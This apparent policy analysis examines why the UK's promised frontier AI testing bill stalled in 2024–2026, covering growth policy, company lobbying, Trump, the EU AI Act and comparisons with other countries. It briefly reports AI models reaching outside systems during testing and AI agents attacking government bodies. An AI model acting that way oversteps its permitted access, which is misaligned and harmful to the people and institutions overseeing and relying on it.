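Within days of the UK's July 2024 election, the government commissioned Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI, to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government published it on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, but much of the work was done months earlier. Clifford's footnotes cite interviews with business leaders in August 2024 and many documents consulted on 15 October, three weeks before the American election. He could have revised the text until January, but Trump's victory is unlikely to have shaped his basic approach.

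Critch and Luke quoted Clifford's preference for Britain over "more regulated jurisdictions" as a sign that ministers were already moving towards lighter rules. But a page later Clifford, who wrote the government's growth plan for AI, said it was "essential to act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". He argued that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, and he wanted a quick decision on regulation, which ministers later postponed.

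He added the condition that any regulation of frontier models should make it a top priority to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. Anyone who believed that companies cooperated with AISI because testing was voluntary could take this as a warning against making it compulsory. Patrick Vallance had called the voluntary model "the correct one" two months earlier. So an official who cared about growth could have opposed the short bill while strongly supporting the testing.

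Ministers accepted the recommendation the same day in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025). In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said it would consult on legislation "to provide regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and to protect the public from the critical risks of the next generation of models. DSIT also said the government intended to make AISI a statutory body.

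The simplest version of the growth explanation has a problem, because growth had been the government's first priority for six months and DSIT was using it as an argument for the bill. If growth did stop the bill, either ministers must have changed their minds about whether a law would attract or repel investment, or colleagues who had never agreed with DSIT must have got their way.

Keir Starmer's speech that day does not settle which it was. He said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", so that any rules would be proportionate and grounded in the science. Kyle wanted the law first, to guarantee the testing. But AISI had already been testing models by agreement for more than a year, and Starmer could have thought it had learned enough to justify a short bill, so his remark is not a sign that he opposed one.

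### The promises DSIT kept

DSIT put a delivery date beside each of Clifford's 50 recommendations, so readers can compare its progress on the bill with its progress on the other recommendations. It promised a long-term plan for computing power by spring 2025, and Kyle published one in July. It promised to choose more sites for AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get help with planning approval and electricity, and by September Kyle was talking about sites in Wales and Scotland as well as the first one, in Oxfordshire. The recommendation directly after the one on frontier models was to reform copyright law so that developers could train models more easily, and DSIT had opened a consultation on this before Clifford's plan came out.

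The department was often late, but it did produce what AI companies wanted, while the consultation on binding rules for them never opened. General slowness in Westminster does not explain this difference well. The growth agenda and company lobbying both do, and so does a wish to accommodate the Trump administration, which had no reason to object to British data centres.

The comparison is imperfect because a computing plan needs money and a document, while a law needs the agreement of several departments and time in Parliament. The copyright consultation is the fairest comparison, since it also concerned legislation and was at least as contentious as the bill.

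### How Kyle talked about regulation

As soon as the plan appeared, lawyers at Hogan Lovells noticed a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth" (*Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*). Taylor Wessing (2025) found that the AI industry had largely welcomed it.

Kyle's own speeches put more emphasis on the absence of over-regulation as the summer went on. In *Peter Kyle’s speech at Giant Ideas* on 16 June 2025, he quoted Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that Britain was in a "Goldilocks" moment for AI. Kyle said universities, start-ups and ambition had made the country just right for investors. When he repeated the remark in *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025* on 3 September, he said it was because Britain was "not burdened by over-regulation, or a lack of ambition".

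Kyle did not mention the bill in either speech. The omission in June means little, because the government had repeated its commitment to a law at London Tech Week days before, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. The omission in September is more telling, because Kyle told business leaders that he knew regulation was "a crucial issue for many of you" and then talked about faster approvals for new products. It was one of his last speeches in the job, and by then he was treating regulation mainly as a process to speed up.

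### Would the bill have driven investment away?

The investment figures do not suggest that the promise of a law deterred investors. DSIT counted more than £25 billion of private investment in new data centres announced between July 2024 and the end of that year, when Kyle was publicly promising the short bill. In September 2025, when Labour had not yet given up on the law, he put investment in British AI over the government's first 12 months at more than £44 billion and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies expanding in London.

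Investors may have doubted that the law would ever pass. Many also had no reason to care about it, because the companies Kyle credited with large data centre investments, such as Vantage Data Centres and Nscale, do not develop frontier models.

A developer also could not have avoided the short bill by building its data centres in another country, because the testing duty would presumably have covered any model on sale in Britain, wherever it was trained. The only sure way to avoid the duty would have been to keep the model off the British market. Where companies build data centres depends much more on electricity, land and planning permission than on a testing duty.

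The bill could still have reduced investment in Britain if developers had chosen to punish ministers for it or had taken it as a sign of heavier rules to come. But ministers would have learned about that risk mostly from the companies, so if fear of losing investment did stop the bill, lobbying probably helped create that fear.

Growth can also be an argument for regulation. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that people and businesses will not adopt AI they don't trust, so weak safeguards put the economic benefits at risk. City AM likewise described uncertainty about regulation as a drag on growth. A government focused on growth could have found reasons, as DSIT did in January 2025, to introduce the short bill.

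### The Treasury and the regulators

Clifford also wanted existing regulators to do more for growth. He reminded them of their Growth Duty, a legal obligation to take economic growth into account, and recommended that each report yearly on how it had helped AI innovation. He suggested that if this failed, ministers could consider a central body with the power to issue licences that override other regulators' rules.

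DSIT agreed to the yearly accounts and said it would assess, with the Treasury's support, how regulators planned to reduce AI's risks and drive growth. By September Kyle was challenging the regulators to "use every tool at your disposal" to get products to market quickly, without sacrificing safety. He offered five of them a total of up to £2.7 million to help them do this.

None of this shows that the Treasury blocked the bill, because the pressure was on regulators that enforce existing law, and the short bill would have created a new duty. But by 2026 ministers were telling Parliament that, instead of the bill, those existing regulators could deal with AI at the point of use, and the regulators by then had instructions to help AI companies grow.

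### Who had access to ministers

*The silent coup*, Dunn's (2026) investigation for the New Statesman, describes a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Vallance introduced Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis told ministers that AI could bring both economic growth and a more productive state. The ministers had spent their first months in office discovering how little money they had, and Simon Case, then the country's most senior civil servant, told Dunn that such presentations made them think AI was "the way out of this problem".

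Hassabis ran a company that the short bill would have covered, and Case, who was in the room, describes him changing how the cabinet felt about AI. But Dunn doesn't report that Hassabis mentioned regulation, and Kyle was still promising the bill in December. Hassabis could have affected the bill indirectly, because Kyle needed his colleagues' agreement to publish a consultation, and ministers who had just come to see AI as a rescue may have been in no hurry to discuss its dangers.

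Starmer had also been talking privately to Hassabis, Clifford and Tony Blair, whose institute gets most of its money from the foundation of Larry Ellison, an American technology billionaire. Kyle also met technology executives while in office. He said in his Mansion House speech that he had spent "ages" before the election asking businesses what they needed, and that they had wanted regulatory reform. Labour still put the binding law in its manifesto, so companies with access to its politicians did not always get a softer policy.

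Dunn reports that 60 members of the House of Lords have a declarable interest in an AI company, and that the government has awarded more than £476 million in AI consultancy contracts, mostly since 2022. These figures are poor evidence about the bill. Some of the contracts date from the Conservative government, and consultants who help departments use AI have no obvious stake in whether OpenAI must submit a model for testing. The Lords also fought harder than the Commons for rules on AI, through its copyright amendments and its repeated questions about the missing bill.

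A lobbyist for one of the world's largest technology companies told Dunn in the summer of 2025 that meaningful AI regulation was a distant prospect, because Westminster had taken two decades to start regulating social media and only about 30 parliamentarians really understood AI. This account supports the idea that the bill was held up inside Westminster at least as well as it supports the idea that lobbying delayed it, although a lobbyist who had helped to stop the bill might not say so to a journalist.

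Dunn writes that businesses with an interest in AI tell ministers that Britain is a small market. They say the giants of Silicon Valley would like to invest there but do not need to, and could take their planned data centres elsewhere. This closely resembles the worry that the Guardian's source described in February 2025. Dunn does not identify the companies or date their remarks, and does not connect them to the frontier AI bill.

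Showing that lobbying delayed the bill would require knowing what a company asked for and whether ministers changed course afterwards. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but entries normally describe the subject in only a few words. Notes of the meetings and letters from the companies would be far better evidence.

Voters were unlikely to punish ministers for keeping their promise. YouGov polling cited by City AM found that three quarters of the public wanted AISI to have statutory powers and only 9 per cent trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. That makes it more likely that some less visible pressure weighed against the bill. But people often tell pollsters they support a law whose absence they would never notice, so ministers could also have neglected the bill out of indifference.

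### Did the companies oppose a law?

Kyle had assured developers that the short bill would not change the content of their commitments, so those already submitting their models for testing had little to lose. They might even have benefited, because a law would have forced less cooperative rivals to do the same. Companies that wanted to be able to refuse a test had the most reason to object.

A cooperative developer also had reasons to dislike the bill. A legal duty, unlike a voluntary promise, would still apply if a test threatened to delay an important release. Peers might also have amended the bill to make it stricter.

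Companies' public statements about other laws give some idea of their attitudes. OpenAI replied to the government's copyright consultation in April 2025 with its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025). In a statement on that response, OpenAI said that Britain could become "the AI capital of Europe" by avoiding policy uncertainty, or else "cede AI leadership" to others. OpenAI was openly arguing to the British government that AI development could go elsewhere, but the argument was about training data. Lobbying on copyright could have affected the frontier AI bill only after Kyle decided to combine the two.

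Developers disagreed about safety laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in September 2025, according to CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern AI*. OpenAI originally opposed the California law that it later wanted to strengthen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had earlier complained about the Sunak government's focus on safety, saying "You're putting people off AI."

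OpenAI changed its position in 2026. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53, a request that Fortune (2026) presents as a break with the assumption that companies always want less regulation. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the US Congress for mandatory national safety rules that would depend on what a model can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treats this as a reversal.

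On 13 October, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The committee had told the companies in advance that it might ask whether testing before release should be legally mandatory (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). At the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic urged the MPs to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of a Wired report (*OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ*, 2026).

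| Date | Company | Position | Where the rules would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Warned against uncertainty over copyright | Britain |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed a frontier safety law | California |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Asked for additions to the same law | California |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Called for mandatory safety rules | United States |
| October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Urged MPs to regulate AI | Britain |

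These calls do not show what the companies wanted in early 2025. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) explains that OpenAI appealed to Congress after several incidents in which AI models reached outside systems during testing. A company that came to support regulation because of events in 2026 could easily have lobbied against it the year before, and OpenAI's early opposition in California makes that more plausible.

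A company can also support regulation in general but resist a particular law. The Next Web points out that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list for Congress. In July, Lehane (2026) had described American rules in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as the groundwork for a "US-led global framework", and a separate British law might not fit that framework well.

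The calls weaken the lobbying explanation for the last months of 2026, because two of the most important developers had now told Parliament to go ahead. Yet in December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was still warning that a British law could leave the country without access to the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He may have had other developers in mind, or he may have doubted that the two meant what they said.

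### One cause or three?

The Guardian's source said ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Most of the companies the bill would have covered are American, so growth, lobbying and Trump could all have contributed to that worry. Once Trump had scrapped Biden's rules, companies could warn more convincingly that they had better places to invest, and ministers who needed the investment had more reason to listen. A Downing Street spokesperson gave Dunn a reason close to this, saying that Britain had to have a "stronger partnership" on AI with the United States.

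If that is what happened, Trump helped to cause the delay, but ministers were accommodating American companies rather than his administration. The distinction matters because ministers worried about companies could drop their objections once the companies asked for a law, whereas ministers worried about the White House would have to wait for a signal from Washington.

The dates of the companies' warnings would help to separate these causes. Outsiders already suspected in July 2024 that ministers were putting growth ahead of the bill. If companies made the same threats to go elsewhere before November 2024 as they did afterwards, Trump's return added little. If the threats began or became more specific in January and February 2025, his return was probably the deciding factor.

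It would also help to know who raised concerns about the bill inside government. An objection from the Treasury or from officials negotiating a data centre would suggest that the growth agenda held the bill back, particularly if no company had complained. The same objection copied from a company's letter would suggest lobbying. Advice from the embassy about how Trump's officials would react would suggest neither, even if it also mentioned investment.

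Ministers' public position on AISI's legal status doesn't fit any of the three causes well. Making the institute a statutory body would have cost developers nothing and given investors no reason to leave. The Trump administration was content to cooperate with AISI, at least on voluntary testing. Ministers could have kept this half of the short bill and dropped compulsory testing, but in February 2026 Kanishka Narayan said he saw no need to make AISI statutory. Ministers may have thought the change too small to deserve its own bill, or they may have lost interest in the whole project.

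## Does a wish to differ from the EU explain the delay?

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, the year Labour promised the frontier AI bill. Ministers may have delayed the bill to make Britain look less strict than the EU, or to see how the EU's rules worked before writing their own. But the short bill was already far narrower than the AI Act, so Britain could have passed it and still looked less strict. Learning from the EU's rules would have required waiting, but ministers moved further from passing a law as those rules became clearer.

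### What the EU requires of frontier developers

EU policymakers originally meant the AI Act to cover only applications of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. They added the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 (Bertuzzi, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Developers of any general-purpose model must now document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber attacks and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

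These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2026, and it must wait until August 2027 for models already on the market. A voluntary code of practice lets developers show that they comply, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models (the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)). Most of the leading Western developers signed it, though Meta did not.

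The EU has since softened other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and they became law on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The changes postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product.

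The EU kept to its original dates for the duties on frontier developers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A British minister could fairly have cited an EU retreat on high-risk uses in 2026, but not one on frontier models.

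### Doing "our own thing"

Ministers talked most openly about differing from the EU on 13 January 2025, when they published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) said Britain was now in control of its own rules and added, "So we will go our own way on this." He had already written in the Financial Times that Britain did not need to follow "a U.S. or an EU path", according to Courthouse News. Feryal Clark, the AI minister, told CNBC it was important to "do our own thing", NBC Bay Area reported in *The UK wants to do its ‘own thing’ on AI regulation*.

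But ministers were still promising the bill, so the government evidently did not think that differing from the EU ruled out a law on frontier models. Ministers set the spring date for the consultation that same day, and Clark told CNBC that they would work with the industry to bring the law forward as the manifesto had said. John Buyers, a lawyer at Osborne Clarke, said sources had told him that a consultation was "waiting to be released".

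Scott Singer, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, sees Britain as placing itself between the United States and the EU. If that was the aim, the short bill suited it fairly well, since it would have been narrower than the AI Act and firmer than anything in American federal law. But Trump changed the American position by revoking Biden's executive order, and a bill that had looked like a compromise in December looked closer to the EU's approach by February. On this reading, Britain's wish to stay in the middle helps explain the delay, but only because of what Trump had done.

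The wish to look less strict than the EU can't by itself explain the delay either, because ministers had held it throughout. They kept promising their own law for another year after the EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The wish could explain their change of course in 2025 only if something had made it stronger. JD Vance's attack on European regulation in Paris that February might have done so, by making any resemblance to the EU more awkward in Washington. In that case, the EU would matter mainly because Washington disliked its approach.

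A better argument for this explanation is that the short bill, though narrower than the AI Act, was not lighter in every respect. Under the EU's rules, developers largely assess their own models. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves. The Commission can evaluate a model if it has concerns, but the short bill would have required developers to submit their most powerful models to a government body before release. A company could have told ministers that Britain was about to require more than the EU on this point, although none is known to have done so.

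The bill would also have made it harder for ministers to distinguish Britain from the EU when appealing to investors. Patrick Vallance told MPs in February 2025 that Britain differed from the EU because it was trying to regulate the use of AI, but the EU regulates uses too, and more heavily. Britain differed in having no general AI law, and the bill would have made it more like the EU in one respect. Without the bill, ministers could tell investors that Britain had no AI act of any kind. That was useful to a government that wanted their data centres, but this motive is hard to separate from the growth agenda.

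No minister is known to have given the EU as the reason for the delay. Vallance's remarks about harmonising rules at that same hearing suggest he wanted a common approach. In a November 2025 answer published by Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan wrote that Britain was discussing regulation with the EU. When an MP asked him about closer alignment, he talked of building "British sovereign strength" and working with European allies, according to Hansard's *EU Regulatory Alignment*.

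According to Constantin, Jonathan Reynolds objected in December 2026 that a British law might cut the country off from the newest models. There is some evidence on this from the EU, where Bertuzzi expects that some of the most advanced models may launch a few weeks later than elsewhere while companies finish their compliance work. Developers might take longer to launch in a smaller market like the UK. But the leading developers were already giving AISI their models to test, so requiring them to do so should have added little delay.

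### Waiting for the EU's rules to settle

A minister could have had a sensible reason to wait for the EU. British drafters had to turn companies' loose safety promises into legal duties, and the EU's code drafters were working on much the same problem. The code was due by 2 May 2025 but did not appear until 10 July, according to *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Delaying a British bill from spring to summer would have let DSIT borrow from the finished text, or at least avoid contradicting it.

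The Guardian reported in February that the bill had been put back to summer at the earliest, which fits this explanation quite well. In January, Chris Mooney, a lawyer at Marriott Harrison, had told CNBC that Britain was taking a "wait and see" approach while the EU moved ahead. But he was describing British AI policy in general, and the Guardian's sources did not mention the code.

A wish to differ from the EU explains the delay less well after the code appeared in July. If ministers had been waiting for the code, they should have returned to the short bill once they could read it. Instead, eleven days after it appeared, Vallance told peers that it would be wrong to rush a wider bill. Waiting to see the EU enforce its rules doesn't explain the ministers' new position either, because they settled on it before August 2026, the earliest that enforcement could begin. By then, Liz Kendall had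 told peers that the government would proceed case by case, and the King's Speech had left the bill out.

Waiting doesn't explain why the consultation never opened, either. DSIT could usefully have asked companies how a British law should fit with the code while the code was still in draft. The department also had reason to ask because of Northern Ireland. In his November answer, Narayan mentioned an EU proposal to apply the AI Act there to a limited extent, so a developer could have faced parts of both regimes within the United Kingdom.

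Ministers might also have concluded that they could rely on the EU's rules. Large developers often apply the strictest rules they face to all their operations, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect", so Britain might get some of the benefit of the AI Act without passing its own law. But the companies' reports go to the Commission rather than to AISI, and a government that had boasted of its freedom from EU law would have been embarrassed to make this argument. Relying on the EU would also be a reason to drop the bill rather than delay it, and ministers said for most of 2025 that they were not dropping it.

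### Governments facing the same White House

Other governments had AI laws in progress when Trump returned. If his return was enough to stop such laws, they should have hesitated too.

| Government | Decision | Date | Trump's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Governor vetoed a frontier safety bill | 29 September 2024 | Candidate |
| South Korea | Parliament passed a broad AI law | 26 December 2024 | President-elect |
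| Canada | AI bill lapsed when Parliament was suspended | 6 January 2025 | President-elect |
| Japan | Parliament passed an AI law without penalties | 28 May 2025 | In office |
| California | Governor signed a narrower safety law, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | In office |
| Australia | Government set aside plans for mandatory rules | 2 December 2025 | In office |
| South Korea | Law took effect, with fines on hold for at least a year | 22 January 2026 | In office |

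California's SB 53 is the closest of these laws to the short bill. It covers only large frontier developers, who must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it with Trump in office, a year after vetoing a stricter bill while Biden was president. But an American state doesn't negotiate tariffs with Washington, so the law's passage is weak evidence of how a foreign government would weigh the risk. It is better evidence about the risk to investment, because California legislated despite having more AI companies to lose than Britain did.

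South Korea did have to negotiate tariffs, and it depends on American troops for its defence. It still brought its law into force, including safety duties for the most powerful models. But its parliament had passed the law before Trump's inauguration, so backing out would have meant openly repealing or postponing it. Britain had not yet written its bill and could let the plan lapse without doing either. Japan's parliament passed its law while Trump was in office, but that law mainly promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate, which gave Washington little to object to.

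Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, because Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament when he announced his resignation as prime minister. Someone who knew only the month might well have blamed Trump. That June, Canada did give way to him on technology, dropping its digital services tax two days after he publicly broke off trade talks over it. Trump was willing to name a foreign measure he wanted gone, but he is not known to have named the British bill, which makes an explicit request less likely.

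Australia is the best match for Britain. Its centre-left government proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI in September 2024 but had not made them law by December 2025, when it decided to rely mainly on existing laws and announced an AI safety institute. Narayan was moving towards nearly the same position that winter. Both governments could have been responding to Trump, but they also dealt with the same companies and had similar worries about growth. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, had urged it in August 2025 to pause the mandatory rules.

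Australia may since have changed its position. According to Westminster Brief, a peer told the Lords on 16 July 2026 that Australia "will be adopting mandatory standards for AI" and asked whether Britain would follow. The minister replied by talking about infrastructure, skills and regulation suited to each context. The peer gave no details of the standards. If they bind frontier developers, a government much like Britain's will have returned to regulation while Trump is still in office.

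The Trump administration was far more openly hostile to the EU than to Britain. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington had treated the enforcement of EU rules on digital markets as an attack on American commercial interests. The EU still kept its duties on frontier developers. But its market is much larger than Britain's, so companies and Washington have more to lose from a quarrel with it, and its law was already in force when Trump returned to office.

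These cases show that a government could regulate frontier AI with Trump in office, but they can't establish what effect he had on the British bill. There are only a handful, and they differ in market size, dependence on American protection, and what their laws demand of companies. The clearest pattern is that South Korea and the EU, which had passed their laws before Trump took office, kept them, while Canada, Australia and Britain, which had only bills or plans, ended 2025 without a law. Fear of Trump could explain that pattern, but so could lobbying, worries about growth or a crowded parliamentary timetable.

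## Did the bill come back in 2026, when Washington's position changed?

The frontier AI bill did not come back in 2026. In October the White House reportedly dropped its objection to AISI testing unreleased American models, which should have made the bill easier to introduce if ministers had been holding it back to accommodate Washington. Britain's new government added a clause to a cyber security bill and planned an international agreement, but in December its business secretary argued against a British testing law. This is only weak evidence against the Trump explanation, because Washington's position had softened less than the headlines suggested and much had changed in London too.

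### What Starmer's ministers left unfinished

The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include the bill, and in the Lords debate three weeks later ministers offered only regulation at the point of use. But in September the Guardian reported that Keir Starmer's ministers had begun work on compulsory pre-release testing of models, the main measure in the short bill, and that the work lapsed in the turmoil of Starmer's last months in office. The report is consistent with Kanishka Narayan's refusal in July to rule out legislation, but not with Liz Kendall's statement in March that the government would proceed case by case.

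If the Guardian was right, this counts against the claim that Trump had killed the idea. Ministers returned to it while he was in office and before any reported softening in Washington, and British politics interrupted them. But starting work is easy, and ministers had also done so in 2024. A fear of annoying Washington would matter most when they had to publish something, and they never reached that point in 2026.

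Andy Burnham took over in July and abolished DSIT, the department responsible for the bill, leaving AI policy spread across several others. The Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department issued the government's main AI announcement of the autumn, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The business department, which had absorbed much of DSIT, was not among them. Narayan was still AI minister but now made his statements from the Cabinet Office, and Patrick Vallance chaired an AI taskforce that reported to the prime minister.

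A reorganisation like this can easily stall a bill, because somebody has to decide which minister is responsible for it. But it can't fully explain why there was no frontier AI bill, since within three months the same government had written new AI powers into another bill.

### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

The case for a law became more urgent that autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes reports of AI agents from American developers attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had also resigned, saying AI companies were failing to "act responsibly".

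At Labour's conference, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, by then at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks being sued by the copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

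Even if Narayan had been right about copyright, he would not have answered the case for the short bill, which was aimed at models that companies mostly build in America and then release in Britain. British copyright law does little about those models, as Breese's account of a recent case shows. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

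Narayan did not mention Washington. He may have thought the bill unnecessary, or he may have wanted to give a reason that would not cause trouble abroad. His copyright argument was weak enough to make one suspect it was not his main one, but ministers at party conferences often use weak arguments for positions they sincerely hold.

### Washington's request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Asked to justify the policy, the official said, "Because they're American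 companies".

Anthropic appears to have complied. It released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations, did not give it to AISI, and said it was working with the American government to widen access.

The official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with Narayan's statement in July that AISI was receiving recent models from the leading developers before release. But Stan reports, citing Bloomberg, that Washington had done something similar earlier in the year, when it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

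The evidence for this request is much better than the evidence for the motive in the Guardian's 2025 story. Politico relied on a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, and Anthropic's announcement was consistent with it. Because this request reached the press and a British official was willing to confirm it, it is a little less likely that a similar request about the bill stayed secret in 2025. The difference is small because two companies and their staff had to know about the 2026 request, whereas a private request to a British minister could have stayed between a few people.

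Security may not have been the only motive. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, reports that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the story appeared, but no public evidence connects their meeting to the request.

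The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Washington gave no public reason, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan.

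The next day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said ministers had worked with the developers and the American government "to retain access" for AISI. The talks had taken place at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. He said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, but named only Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model. The reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement does not establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

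"Reversal" may also be too strong a word. Washington had asked the companies to wait for an American review, and some of those reviews may simply have finished. Either way, ministers had spent several weeks trying to recover something Britain had taken for granted in the summer.

### How much had Washington softened?

The reversal put AISI back roughly where it had been in July, testing models with the developers' consent. This line was softer than September's but no softer than the one in May, when ministers left the bill out of the King's Speech. The Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025 had already promised cooperation on testing. Washington had still not said whether it would accept a British law requiring American companies to take part. Its agreement to such a law would have been the real test of the Trump explanation.

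On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters said his opposition to binding safety requirements appeared to be shifting. But Butcher says Trump was still arguing that American developers should largely police themselves, and had recently presided over the signing of a self-regulation accord in Washington. In September Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A British minister could not have concluded from these signals in October that Washington would welcome a British testing law.

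The episode also strengthened the case for giving AISI a legal right to see models, because under the voluntary arrangement Anthropic could do what the White House asked without breaking any British rule. But it made such a law look more dangerous too. If the short bill had been in force, a developer in Anthropic's position would have had to refuse the White House, break British law or keep the model out of Britain, and most would probably have kept it out. A duty that applied to models released in Britain might also not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations.

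### The clause in the cyber security bill

Ministers put their new AI powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for services such as energy, health and drinking water. Parliament had carried the bill over into the new session in May, and it had reached the Lords by 17 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

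Backbenchers had already tried to use it to regulate AI. At the Commons report stage, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions. They wrote in their explanatory note, published by UK Parliament, that they wanted to find out whether the bill covered generative AI models.

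Ministers were moving in the same direction before Washington's request became public. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On 12 October Narayan said ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber attacks and loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting. Ministers tabled their own clause on 19 October.

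There are two different accounts of what it does. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. After consultation with industry, detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers given by an Act.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article in UnHerd, describes much broader powers. In Smith's reading, ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith also complains that ministers tabled the clause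 so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it.

Both accounts could be right, because a clause with a modest purpose can still give ministers wide powers to make rules later. Smith had reason to emphasise how widely those powers could be used, while the government had reason to play this down. If Smith's reading is correct, the clause overlaps with the short bill but would reach developers by a different route.

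| | Short bill, as planned in 2024 | October clause, as Smith describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with the most powerful models | Those whose models critical services rely on |
| Testing | Developers must submit models before release | Ministers may test systems or require developers to do so |
| Penalty for refusing | Never announced | Sanctions |
| Where the details would be settled | In the bill, after a consultation | In later regulations, after a consultation |

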